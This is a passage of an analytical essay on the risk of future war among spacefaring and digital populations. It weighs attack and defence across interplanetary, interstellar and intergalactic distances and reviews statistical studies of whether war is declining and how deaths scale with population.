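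Hanson's later work gives a reason to doubt this for populations that are falling behind in a race. He expects them to prefer a gamble between going much faster and going much slower over a guaranteed middle speed, because an average result would leave them behind for good. The same preference for risk could make war attractive. If a lineage cares only about getting back to the front and has a 1% chance of doing so peacefully, a raid with a 5% chance of getting it there is the better choice, even if failure would destroy it.

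Hanson also asks why poor digital minds wouldn't seize their creditors' property. He answers that most societies contain groups that could take over by force, but revolts are rare. Short people could kill all the tall people, for example, but they have tall friends and can't be sure who would be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart or belong to sharply separate classes, so he recommends letting digital minds live, work and trade among humans.

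This argument relies on familiar cases, not on measurements of how often poor groups rebel. It also applies unevenly to digital minds. Short people have no leader and differ in most other ways, whereas a billion copies of one lawyer might easily act together. If nearly all the debtors were copies and nearly all the creditors were humans, the two groups would look more like the separate classes that Hanson says have rebelled. But if copies owned shares and lent money to one another, a revolt would destroy much of their own savings.

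Employers might prevent revolts by choosing which minds to copy. In a critique of *The Age of Em*, Econlib (2016) asks why they wouldn't copy mainly the most "robot-like" humans, humble people content to serve without complaint. Such workers would be unlikely to rebel against poverty. They might also make obedient soldiers, so the risk of war would depend more on the few who gave them orders.

Scarcity is therefore most dangerous where ownership is unsettled. A poor population whose neighbours' property is secure may have no better option than to stop growing. Around an unclaimed star, those who arrive second get nothing, and it is unclear whose property an attacker has violated. Agreeing on a division removes that problem for as long as the parties enforce it, although a group that has outgrown its share will have more and more reason to ask for new terms.

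### Growth by choice

None of this has to happen if people decide to have fewer descendants. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth keeps wages near subsistence, but his model has fit humans poorly over the last two centuries. A review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib calls the model a "colossal failure" for biological people, whose wealth has grown much faster than their numbers, but accepts that it could work for minds that anyone can copy.

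Hanson explains the human record by arguing that selection hasn't had time to act. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for a century. If one person in a million belongs to a group that grows by 3% a year while the rest of the population stays constant, the group will make up half the population after about 470 years. In practice, many children born into such groups leave or want smaller families. Copies would keep their original's attitude to copying much more reliably, at least until their experiences changed them.

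Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, argued that selection would work the other way, because aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves soon after inventing weapons able to do so. Only peaceful ones would last long enough to settle much of the galaxy, and Sagan and Newman were willing to assume that their populations wouldn't grow at all. The argument is plausible for a civilisation confined to one planet, but weaker once settlers have spread out, because other colonies with the same habits may survive when one destroys itself. Hanson's *The Great Filter* adds that those who choose not to multiply are eventually outnumbered by those who do.

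A population can stay small in a growing world if its defences are strong enough that its neighbours can't take what it has. Assadi lists three ways to escape competitive pressure, any one of which might be enough: a strong defensive advantage like this, a world government, or very strong cooperation between separate powers.

Assadi suggests estimating the risk by multiplying the chances that each of the three will be absent. Someone who gave each a 70% chance of existing, even if the others failed, would estimate a 2.7% chance that none existed. The risk is at least that high only for someone who thinks competition always wins without them. Countries today keep many rules that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as strict limits on nuclear power, and competition hasn't yet eliminated those rules. Assadi thinks that may be because technology changes too quickly for selection to catch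 up. If technology eventually stops improving, selection would have millions of years to eliminate the rules that do put a population at a disadvantage.

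## Physical calculations of attack and defence across space

A population that has stopped growing can survive among larger neighbours if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. Hanson assumed that even a moderately developed colony would have this defensive advantage, while Deudney expects attackers to have the advantage throughout the solar system. Calculation can settle part of the disagreement, because known physics determines how much energy a projectile carries, how far a beam spreads and how much warning a defender gets. The answers vary so much with distance that a war with Mars would have little in common with a war with another galaxy.

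### Fragile homes in one solar system

People on Mars or an asteroid would live behind walls that hold in their air, and a large enough hole in one dome could kill thousands. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* reports that the astrobiologist Charles Cockell thinks this fragility could keep the peace, much as nuclear weapons have helped to do on Earth. A colony on Mars would be too fragile to start a war until engineers had given the whole planet breathable air, and settlements on asteroids and moons would always be vulnerable.

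Earth has weaknesses too. Crawford and Baxter (2015), in *The lethality of interplanetary warfare*, stress how much energy interplanetary societies would command. Nautilus cites their point that Earth's strong gravity speeds up anything thrown at it. The added speed matters mainly for slow projectiles. A rock approaching at 5 kilometres a second would hit Earth with three times as much energy as it would hit Mars, but at 60 kilometres a second the difference is only about 3%.

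Forrest Landry draws the opposite conclusion from the same fragility. Landry expects the technologies of Earth and Mars to diverge until neither side can tell what weapons the other has. Each would know only that the other could destroy it without warning, so one would eventually strike first.

The light delay is a weak basis for this forecast. Signals between Earth and Mars take at most 22 minutes, so a spy's report from Mars would reach Earth only slightly later than one from another country. Missiles would also give plenty of warning. At 100 kilometres a second, far faster than any spacecraft leaves Earth today, a missile from Mars would take about six days when the planets are closest, so the victim could launch its own missiles long before the first ones landed. Digital minds running a thousand times faster than humans would experience those six days as about 17 years.

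Some weapons would fit Landry's fears better. An attacker could hide warheads among thousands of decoys, or release a deadly virus before anyone knew a war had begun. A laser would give no warning. A beam with a wavelength of one micrometre, sent from an array one kilometre wide, would have a radius of only about 70 metres when it reached Mars at its closest.

Fragility therefore deters an attack, as in Cockell's situation, when two planets have fragile cities but missiles hidden well enough to survive a first strike. If each planet's missiles are as exposed as its cities, fragility invites an attack, as in Landry's.

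Stronger habitats would change both arguments. The chapter *Disobedience in Outer Space* discusses rebellion inside settlements and suggests designing habitats to limit the damage from violence. A settlement divided into 100 sealed sections might lose 1% of its people to a single hole instead of all of them. Rebels would then have less reason to hold back, but a rival settlement would gain much less from a surprise attack. The second effect is probably more important for preventing war between settlements.

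Fragile settlements may also fight without trying to destroy each other. According to Nautilus, enemies in the solar system would cut off supplies, attack cargo ships and jam radio signals until one side gives up. A feature in Inverse likewise suggests that the danger of mutual destruction could make "laser-free insurgencies" normal. A blockade can still kill everyone in a habitat that imports its food, but it leaves time to negotiate.

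Armed forces already argue about the offence-defence balance in orbit around Earth. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls it a misperception that attackers dominate there, and warns that states which believe it rule out ways of reassuring each other. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in an article in The Space Review, says attack can look stronger because space has no terrain to slow an attacker and few targets to destroy. Defenders can change the number of targets. A country that relies on three large satellites could lose them all in an hour, while one that spreads the same work over 3,000 small ones could lose hundreds and keep operating.

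### Asteroids as weapons

In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that any technology able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Changing an asteroid's speed by about 2 centimetres a second ten years before it reaches Earth moves it by one Earth radius, which could prevent a collision or turn a narrow miss into one. An attacker would also have far more asteroids to use than a defender would have to deflect. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so roughly 3,600 asteroids pass within its distance for each one that strikes Earth, if the effect of Earth's gravity is ignored.

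However, aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, because an attacker has to hit a small moving target, while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss. If the victim notices in time, it can deflect the asteroid with another small push.

In the essay *Colder Wars*, the writer Gwern imagines attackers from another star who secretly enter the Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. The belt contains an estimated 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometres across, too many to patrol easily. The attackers could send some of these objects, or smaller ones, towards the inner planets.

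Attackers could try to hit Earth with a body as massive as Halley's Comet, about 2 × 10^14 kilograms, that circles the Sun at 40 times Earth's distance. Moving it onto an orbit that reaches Earth would take at least 1.5 × 10^21 joules, more than humanity now uses in two years. It would hit with about 20 times that energy, roughly a thousand times the explosive power of the world's nuclear weapons, but it would take 46 years to arrive. If the attackers delivered the push within one year, they would have to put out more than twice as much power as humanity now uses, which would be hard to hide from good telescopes.

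Gwern grants that a planet has advantages over a fleet of warships. Its defenders can see the fleet coming, bury their weapons hundreds of metres deep and cool them with an ocean. But attackers could install lasers on the asteroid, using its rock for cover and its ice for cooling. The planet's defenders would have to win the battle completely, while the asteroid's defences would only have to last until impact. Gwern isn't sure which side would win. The planet's defenders are in a stronger position if they start decades ahead, because they can keep building weapons while the asteroid is on its way.

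### Projectiles between stars

An interstellar spacecraft is dangerous even if it carries no weapon. In *MAD with Aliens?*, Korhonen calculates the kinetic energy of a 1,000-kilogram craft at several speeds. At a tenth of the speed of light, it carries the equivalent of about 107 megatons of TNT, roughly twice the largest nuclear explosion ever set off. At half the speed of light, it carries 3,330 megatons, about half the power of all nuclear weapons combined. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, a single kilogram carries about 28 megatons.

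A missile travelling at 0.9*c* follows closely behind the light that reveals it. If defenders first see one at a distance of one light-hour, which measured from the Sun falls between the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, the light has taken 3,600 seconds to reach them. The missile takes 4,000 seconds to cover the same distance, so they have 400 seconds before it arrives.

| Where defenders first see the missile | Warning at 0.1*c* | Warning at 0.9*c* | Warning at 0.99*c* |
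|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-hour away | 9 hours | 400 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 1 light-year away | 9 years | 41 days | 4 days |
| 2.5 million light-years away | 22.5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |

Present technology would provide very little warning. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might spot the heat of a large probe heading for Earth at 0.12*c* when the probe was 10 to 20 times as far away as the Sun. It would hit 10 to 20 hours later with the energy of 145,000 megatons of TNT.

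With more warning, defenders can make a missile miss by pushing it slightly, instead of destroying it. Suppose they fire a laser as soon as they see a missile approaching Earth at 0.9*c*. If they first saw it one light-hour away, the beam would reach it about 210 seconds before impact and would have to push it sideways at 30 kilometres a second. If they first saw it one light-year away, about 3.5 metres a second would be enough. A missile with its own engine could steer back, so the defenders would have to blind its sensors, damage its engine or keep pushing until it ran out of fuel.

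Seeing a missile that far away is the hard part. *Starship Detection*, an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, explains that many proposed ways of detecting a starship work only for observers inside the narrow cone of its exhaust or of the beam that propels it. An accelerating missile's exhaust points away from its target, so the target is outside the exhaust cone. But if the attackers push the missile with a laser, the target may be inside the beam, because some light will spill past the missile and continue ahead of it.

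Gas between the stars would also reveal a fast missile by heating it. At the galactic disc's typical density of about one atom per cubic centimetre, a missile at 0.9*c* would absorb around 120 kilowatts per square metre of its front, nearly 90 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A large missile would glow brightly, but a fist-sized one would give off only about as much heat as a small electric heater.

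### Four conditions for a first strike

Gwern identifies four features of nuclear weapons that made a first strike look attractive early in the Cold War. Attackers could launch from many places at once, each hit was devastating, nothing could stop the missiles, and the victim would see them too late to respond. The essay argues that war between stars would meet all four conditions more fully, so first strikes are "nigh-guaranteed".

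Attacks between stars could come from any direction, and each could be devastating. Whether the other two conditions hold depends on the defender. A planet with no sensors beyond its own orbit meets both, but a population with outposts a light-year from home would have weeks to respond to a missile travelling at 0.9*c*.

In one of Gwern's examples, a billion tons of ice is flying towards New York at half the speed of light, and after a bomb breaks it up, a billion tons of ice still arrives. This is true if the bomb explodes at the last moment, but if it explodes months earlier and the fragments drift apart at a few metres a second, most of them will miss the planet.

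Size limits the attacker as well. Accelerating that much ice to half the speed of light would take about as much energy as humanity now uses in 20 million years. The Sun emits that much in 36 seconds, so a population that collected all of its star's light could launch such attacks regularly. Gwern also imagines a moon moving at nearly the speed of light, but accelerating one as massive as Neptune's moon Triton to 0.9*c* would take the Sun's entire output for about 200,000 years.

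### Attacks that nobody can trace

Gwern points out that Cold War deterrence depended on knowing whom to blame for an attack. Satellites can detect where a missile was launched, and scientists can identify the source of a smuggled bomb from the mixture of isotopes in its fallout.

An attacker could hit its victim with a body from the victim's own Kuiper Belt, which would carry no sign of who had moved it. The attacker could also steal a body from another star system and throw that at the victim, who might then retaliate against the wrong neighbour.

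The strongest part of Gwern's case is that attackers could stay anonymous, but this holds much better for slow attacks than for fast ones. A missile at 0.9*c* travels in almost a straight line. If observers measured its direction to within one arcsecond, or 1/3,600 of a degree, they could trace it back 10 light-years to a region only a few times wider than Earth's orbit. Turning the missile by even one degree to disguise its origin would take a sideways push of about 4,700 kilometres a second. Attackers who wanted to stay anonymous would have to arrive slowly, work unseen in the victim's system and wait decades for the asteroid they had diverted to hit its target.

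Someone also has to survive long enough to use the evidence. People on a planet with 400 seconds' warning may have no time to tell anyone what they have seen, so outposts or neighbouring colonies would need to make the same measurements.

Gwern describes ways for a victim to retaliate even after losing its home. A fleet could wait in deep space, listening for a regular signal, and attack if the signal stopped. A population could also keep heavy projectiles flying towards a rival on paths that would narrowly miss, and the projectiles would change course to hit it if war began.

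A fleet that attacks when a signal from home stops could start a war by accident. If 1,000 settlements each had such a fleet, and each settlement's transmitter broke down once in 10,000 years, one fleet would receive a false alarm every ten years on average. Korhonen notes that interstellar weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, so a survivor loses little by preparing its response slowly, whereas nuclear forces on Earth may have only minutes. A fleet could wait a century to find out whether its home had been destroyed, though it would still need to know who was responsible.

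### Why survivors make an attack risky

Korhonen doubts that a rational civilisation would strike first unless it was almost certain to destroy its victim's ability to respond. The attacker must find every settlement, but its information is always old. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. A strike at nearly the speed of light would arrive about 400 years after the light used to choose the targets had left them. With 100,000 civilisations, the gap would be almost 900 years. Either gap is long enough for a civilisation like ours today to settle other planets or learn to retaliate.

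A few survivors could be enough to rebuild a large population. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people growing by 1% a year would number seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still very short for an attacker trying to make itself safe for good. The attacker could leave machines behind to hunt for survivors, but that would take far more resources.

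Retaliation need not be as destructive as the original attack to deter it. Some nuclear strategists think the ability to hit any ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities contain about 8% of the country's people, so Korhonen suggests that a threat to destroy 1% to 10% of what the attacker has may be enough.

In Korhonen's model, an attacker who is 95% sure of every step has a 19% chance of being punished, and one who is 90% sure has a 34% chance. These figures assume that the steps succeed or fail independently. If good intelligence made them succeed or fail together, the risk at 95% certainty could be as low as 5%. Anonymity would also lower the risk, from 19% to about 10% if survivors had only an even chance of identifying the attacker.

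Korhonen considers a civilisation confined to one star system the most dangerous kind, because it can build interstellar weapons but could lose everything to one attack. Isolated human colonies fit this description, and they might have to decide about war without consulting anyone. Such a colony has the most to fear from its neighbours, but also the most to lose if it attacks one and leaves survivors.

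Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilisation could imitate the signals of a primitive one to see whether anyone attacked it. A would-be attacker couldn't easily rule this out from hundreds of light-years away.

### Beams and moving targets

The most detailed analysis of war at the largest distances is by the researcher Beren Millidge, who in November 2025 considered a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years apart. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours made a video about it in 2026. In Millidge's scenario, each side can use all the energy of its galaxy, collecting starlight with Dyson spheres, swarms of machines that surround a star. Each side can attack with beams, fast projectiles and invasion fleets.

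Millidge's beams could deliver 10^35 watts, about 1% of the Milky Way's starlight. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes roughly 2 × 10^32 joules, so the beams would need about two milliseconds. 80,000 Hours estimates a few microseconds, which is about a thousand times too short. Nobody on Earth would have warning, because the beams would arrive with the first light that could reveal them.

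Focusing the beam is harder than Millidge suggests. All light spreads as it travels, but it spreads less if it leaves through a wider opening, or aperture. With one-micrometre light, an aperture 1,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot at Andromeda's distance with a radius of about 3 × 10^10 metres, a fifth of the distance from Earth to the Sun. A spot with a radius of 300 kilometres would require an aperture about 100 million kilometres wide.

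Nobody would build a solid mirror of that size, but an array of separate lasers could cover the same width. Only part of the array's light would land in the narrow spot. If the lasers filled a millionth of the area, about a millionth of the power would reach the target, and the 10^35-watt beam would need half an hour or more to break up Earth.

Poor focus would make a galaxy's lasers less efficient at killing people on a planet, but the beam would still be deadly. Spread over the spot from the 1,000-kilometre aperture, a 10^35-watt beam would be more than 20 billion times as intense as sunlight.

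Moving unpredictably offers much better protection. An attacker in Andromeda sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Planets and stars follow predictable paths over that time, but a habitat with engines can change course unpredictably. To be sure of hitting the habitat, the attacker must sweep the whole area the habitat could have reached.

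Suppose a habitat can change its velocity by 100 metres a second in a random direction, and that a billion joules per square metre, about enough to vaporise 1.7 centimetres of steel, will destroy it. Doubling the attacker's distance doubles the time the habitat has to move and quadruples the area the attacker has to sweep.

| Distance to the habitat | Radius of the area it could be in | Time to sweep that area with the Sun's whole output |
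|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 63 million kilometres | 9 hours |
| 1,000 light-years | 6.3 billion kilometres | 10 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 1.7 light-years | 65 million years |

Thicker walls help too. A hundred metres of ice would take about 260 times as much energy to vaporise as the steel, so the time needed at 10 light-years would rise from nine hours to about three months. Vaporising the walls of a thousand such habitats would take the laser more than 250 years, while the survivors kept moving and fired back.

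Between galaxies, the attacker would do better to use millions of stars at once. At 10^35 watts, sweeping the area for one steel-walled habitat would take about three months, and doing the same for a billion habitats scattered through the galaxy would take more than 200 million years. Millidge compares attacking such a population to punching holes in a fog. The comparison is fair for neighbouring galaxies, but at 10 light-years dispersal only delays the attacker.

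### Missiles and invasion fleets between galaxies

Missiles can hit moving habitats because they carry sensors and can correct their course as they approach. Millidge imagines trillions of them arriving in waves, timed to land with the laser beams and splitting into smaller warheads near their targets. At 0.9*c* they would have to leave about 280,000 years before the attackers fired their lasers. They would be hard to see in the nearly empty space between galaxies, though dust and gas would heat them once they reached the defenders' galaxy.

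Millidge expects defenders to need far fewer resources to deflect a missile than attackers need to launch it. The raw energy figures support this. Accelerating one kilogram to 0.9*c* takes more than 10^17 joules. Light pressure could give it the 3.5-metre-a-second push described earlier using about 2.4 × 10^9 joules, some 50 million times less.

However, that comparison assumes all the defenders' light hits the missile. At a twentieth of a light-year, the beam from a 1,000-kilometre array would have a radius of about 600 metres, and a fist-sized missile would catch less than a hundred-millionth of the light. The defenders would then spend more than the attackers. They could regain their advantage with a wider array, or with light intense enough to boil material off the missile, because the escaping material pushes the missile much harder than the light does. Swarms of very small missiles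 would therefore be the most serious test of Millidge's conclusion.

Invasion fleets face the worst odds because they have to stop. If a ship's exhaust moves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship slowing down from 0.9*c* must start braking with about 2.5 million tonnes of mass for every tonne that arrives. Slowing down from 0.1*c* requires less than three tonnes, but the journey from Andromeda would then take 25 million years. A braking ship also points its exhaust at the defenders, who could watch it for thousands of years. A magnetic sail, which slows a ship by dragging against thin gas, would give off heat that the defenders could also see.

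Millidge concludes that attackers would usually use more resources in such a war than they could gain, so each galaxy would stay with whoever had settled it. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would end up with more of them by leaving its neighbours alone. Wars would mostly be short and early, between settlers who reached the same galaxy at about the same time. But Millidge allows that someone who hated a neighbour enough might bombard it indefinitely, and that a population not yet dispersed would be an easy target.

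The argument covers only known kinds of weapon. Physics rules out a missile faster than light, but nobody can list every device that engineers might build in the next million years. Millidge also doesn't calculate the total resources that attack or defence would require, so the size of the defenders' advantage remains a matter of judgement.

To be safe from attack, defenders would have to give up large, permanent structures around stars and live in scattered habitats. Digital minds would lose the most, since the largest and fastest ones need their parts close together. Defenders would have to disperse in advance, because a beam arrives without warning. Two galaxies that never fought could still lose a great deal of what they might have achieved, which makes dispersal a form of wasteful competition.

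### Destroying a whole galaxy

Torres and Stone both worry about weapons able to destroy a galaxy. In reply to Torres, Ćirković calculates that scattering all the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. Including the galaxy's dark matter would raise the figure about tenfold. The process would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, so the victims could prepare.

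An attacker could kill the people living around the stars without separating the stars. Breaking up one Earth-sized planet around each of 100 billion stars would take about 2 × 10^43 joules, nearly 30 million times less energy than separating the stars. The Milky Way's stars emit that much energy as light in less than a month. The energy needed to separate the stars therefore rules out one imaginary weapon, but not the danger to a population that lives on planets. It is also barely relevant to the self-replicating machines that worry Stone, because they could take energy from every star they reached.

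### Unequal powers and surprise

Even a strong defensive advantage can't protect a small population from a much richer one. If each unit spent on defence stops ten units of attack, a rival more than ten times as rich can still win. Ćirković says defenders of a star system would have an advantage of several orders of magnitude unless one side's technology is far ahead, which he considers highly unlikely between branches of humanity. He doesn't calculate this advantage. Populations with equal technology can also differ greatly in strength, since a colony founded last century may have all its parent's technology but a millionth of its power.

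Surprise helps attackers most against populations that have gathered in a few places. A population that keeps half of its people around stars could lose that half in the first strike. However, an attacker in Andromeda would wait five million years after firing its beams to see their effect. It would have to keep firing blindly until then, and its descendants might no longer want the war. Between nearby stars, the wait would last only years or decades, so an attacker could correct its mistakes and finish the attack.

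### Machines that copy themselves

*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) cites earlier calculations that self-replicating probes could settle other galaxies using little energy. Sending a one-kilogram probe at 0.9*c* to each of 100 billion stars would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 30 seconds, not counting the fuel needed to stop.

Such probes would shift the balance toward the attacker, who would need only a few to land. If defenders caught all but one in a billion, about 100 would still land. A one-kilogram machine that doubled its mass every year would grow to the mass of a small asteroid, 10^15 kilograms, in 50 years. It could then build beams and missiles at close range, where defenders would have far less warning.

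Defenders would have decades to find a growing factory, which needs power and gives off heat. They could also build their own self-replicating machines, and would start with the industry of whole star systems. The probes would therefore do best where nobody was watching, such as unclaimed systems or regions wrecked by earlier attacks. In Millidge's scenario, the probes arrive only after bombardment has broken the defenders' sensor network.

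### Attacks by software and minds in one building

Distance protects much less against information, such as the self-copying software that Ćirković thinks believers would send instead of armies. A signal needs no fuel to slow down, and defenders can't push it off course. But it can do harm only if someone receives and runs it.

Light delay also makes software attacks less reliable. An attacker 10 light-years away can study only code that is at least 10 years old, and its message will take another 10 years to arrive. By then the victims may have fixed the weakness, just as a habitat may have moved before a laser beam reaches it. Encryption also favours defenders, because a slightly longer key can make a message vastly harder to decipher. But most of this protection depends on recipients being careful about which programs they run. If a trillion minds each had a one-in-a-billion chance of running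 a hostile program, about 1,000 would run it, and each could pass it on to neighbours who trusted them.

Distance does not protect digital minds that share a building. A signal crosses 100 metres in a third of a microsecond, so an attack could be over before anyone noticed. They cannot dodge it, and whoever controls the power supply can stop them all at once. Their safety would depend on how well the hardware separated them and on who had access to the power switches.

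Digital minds would have one defence that humans lack, because destroying a mind's machine doesn't destroy copies stored elsewhere. If a mind keeps backups in 500 separate places and each has an independent 1% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survives is over 99%. An attacker would have to find almost every backup to be sure of victory, and a population that could restore itself from backups would have less need to strike first. The protection fails if one flaw exposes every backup, or if the attacker owns the only machines that could run the surviving copies.

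## The record of past wars

Physics limits what attackers can do to a distant neighbour, but it can't show how often groups that could attack would choose to. The best evidence on that is the history of wars on Earth, though very little of it concerns large-scale conflict apart from the two world wars.

### Whether war is declining

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that every form of violence, from murder to war between states, has declined over the centuries. For war he relied mainly on deaths per 100,000 people. The Second World War killed about 73 million of the world's 2.3 billion people in six years, or around 530 per 100,000 each year. In 2025 all organised violence killed about 3 per 100,000.

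In 2025 there were 65 conflicts that involved at least one state, the most since records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Eight were between states, also a record and up from two in 2023. Thirteen of the 65 killed at least 1,000 people in battle during the year, the most since 1992. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in all, 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) uses the same project's data but puts the total above 255,000.

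Wars are so irregular that a few peaceful or violent decades are weak evidence of a change in risk. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that killed at least 3,000 people each. Those that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average, and a typical gap differed from that average by 114 years. Many of the older death tolls are little better than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb got much the same results when they repeated their analysis with random values from within such ranges and with some of the conflicts left out.

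The computer scientist Aaron Clauset used a shorter but more reliable record to test whether the peace since 1945 reflects a change in the likelihood of large wars. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018), he concluded that the likelihood of a large war between states has not changed in 200 years. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) explains the method. The data cover 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625, which puts it in the deadliest quarter.

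| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes, keeping the real starting dates but giving every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. In 62% of these histories, some stretch was at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003, and in 11% some stretch was as violent as 1914–1939, so luck could easily have produced either period.

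This test favors luck as an explanation, because it counts a peaceful stretch anywhere in a simulated history. If the years 1940–2003 had been chosen in advance and wars had begun at the usual rate, the chance of so few large wars would have been only about 13%, which is still too high to rule out luck.

Clauset ran the simulations past 2003 to find out how long the peace would have to last before it counted as a change. If real large wars kept occurring at the slow post-war rate, their difference from the simulations would become statistically significant only after about 100 more years. Even if no large war began after 2003, reaching significance would take only a few decades less.

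The record has only 95 wars, so if the rate of large wars had halved in 1945, nobody could prove it until about 2100. Clauset accepts that something may have changed, but thinks the change can't have been dramatic. If the war in Ukraine is the only large war that began between 2004 and 2025, the record for those years is about twice as likely at the post-war rate as at the average rate since 1823, which is weak evidence for a change.

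Clauset also objects to Pinker's use of death rates per person. Dividing deaths by world population assumes that every additional person adds equally to the violence of every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so fast that the rate would have fallen even if wars had stayed the same.

Which measure is better depends on the question. The rate measures a person's chance of dying in a war, and there is good evidence that it has fallen. PoliSciData summarises a study that used revised death tolls for 1900–2002 and found that the risk of death in battle dropped after the Second World War and again after the Cold War. The rate is little help in judging whether states have become less willing to fight, because population growth alone can lower it.

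The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tried to measure states' willingness to start conflicts in *Only the Dead* (2019). Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) reports that the median rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, excluding jumps during the world wars, then fell by more than half. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary of the research behind the book, adds that extremely deadly wars are as likely now as in the 1930s.

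Braumoeller found that the rate at which conflicts start depends strongly on international order, the arrangements by which groups of states live together. Reiter (2020) reports in *Only the Dead and the Future of War* that Braumoeller thinks an order may reduce fighting among its members but increase fighting between members and outsiders. If the same is true of settlements in space, several rival federations could be more dangerous than Crawford's single federation.

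Reiter was more hopeful, noting that the world had gone 17 years without a war between states, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine. At Clauset's average of one new war every 1.91 years, a gap that long would very rarely occur by chance. But Clauset's data contain a gap of 18 years, so wars don't begin as evenly as the average suggests. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years after Reiter wrote.

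### Why one war can outweigh the rest

War sizes have a heavy tail, which means that extreme cases are far more common than they are for things like human height. Clauset imagines a country where heights have the same average as in the United States but vary as war sizes do. Most people there would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

In a power law, the probability that a war kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). The chance that it kills more than *x* is (*x*/*m*)^(−(α−1)), where *m* is the size at which the pattern begins. Clauset estimates α at 1.53 and *m* at 7,061 battle deaths, a size that 51 of the 95 wars reached. With these values, a war has a 69% chance of at least doubling in size whether it has killed 10,000 people or a million. Braumoeller told the Modern War Institute that war has "vastly more escalatory potential than most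 people realize".

The formula also shows how the size of the largest war grows with the number of wars. If each of *n* wars has a 1 in *n* chance of exceeding a certain size, about one of them should exceed it. That size is *m* × *n*^(1/(α−1)), or *m* × *n*^1.89 with Clauset's exponent. Ten times as many wars therefore make the largest about 77 times as deadly.

| Wars above 7,061 deaths | Time at the past rate | Rough size of the largest |
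|---|---|---|
| 51 | 181 years | 12 million |
| 510 | 1,800 years | 900 million |
| 5,100 | 18,000 years | 70 billion |

The top row is close to the actual record, in which the Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle. The bottom row has more deaths than the world's eight billion people, so the power law has to break down somewhere below that number.

Cirillo and Taleb build this limit into their estimates. Without it, the tail is so heavy that the average death toll of a war would be infinite. Their estimated average is finite but about twice that of the recorded conflicts, because 2,000 years is too short to include many of the worst cases. No conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the people then alive.

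A larger population would raise the limit on how many people one war could kill. If the population and this limit were both 1,000 times as large and the exponent stayed at 1.53, the average war with more than 7,061 deaths would kill about 26 times as many people. Each person's risk would fall if the number of wars stayed the same, because the population would grow by more than the number of deaths. But if wars also became 1,000 times as common, each person's risk would be about 26 times what it is now.

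These figures are extrapolated a long way from 51 wars. Taken literally, Clauset's exponent implies that about one in 1,600 wars above the threshold would kill more people than are now alive, or about one every 5,700 years, with a margin of error from about 2,200 to 15,000 years. Such a war would be almost 500 times as deadly in battle as any in the data, and the record doesn't show that the odds of a war growing larger stay the same up to that size. However, nobody could have recorded a war that killed everyone, so the lack of one in the record is weaker evidence against such a war than it seems.

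### How deaths grow with population

A fight between two villages can kill a third of the people in them, but war has hardly ever killed that share of a large country's population. Pinker's comparison of states with small societies therefore led to a separate dispute over whether people in small societies are more violent or just live in smaller groups.

The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt argued for the second view in 2017. They found that total war deaths rise with population while the share of people killed falls, and in a passage quoted by Vridar (2019) they complain that Pinker's rates are "blind to actual population sizes". Pinker answers in Scientific American's *Steven Pinker* that they "misdescribe their own data", which suggest that deaths in the First World War were lower in countries with more people. Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined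 over time* quotes the anthropologist Richard Wrangham, who accepts that the share falls with population but agrees with Pinker that many societies without a state have been more violent than states.

Oka, Kissel and colleagues compared 295 societies in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* (2017). The number of people in fighting forces grew in proportion to population raised to the power 0.86, so a society with ten times as many people had a force only about seven times as large. Small societies can call up most of their adults for a short fight, whereas a state has to feed, house and arm a permanent army.

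For the two world wars, Oka and colleagues also related each country's total deaths to its population and found an exponent of 0.82. A country with ten times as many people lost 6.6 times as many, so its total was higher but the share killed was about a third lower. Their formula, deaths = 0.29 × population^0.82, gives these results:

| Country's population | Deaths | Share killed |
|---|---|---|
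| 1 million | 24,000 | 2.4% |
| 100 million | 1.1 million | 1.1% |
| 1 billion | 7 million | 0.7% |
| 1 trillion | 2 billion | 0.2% |

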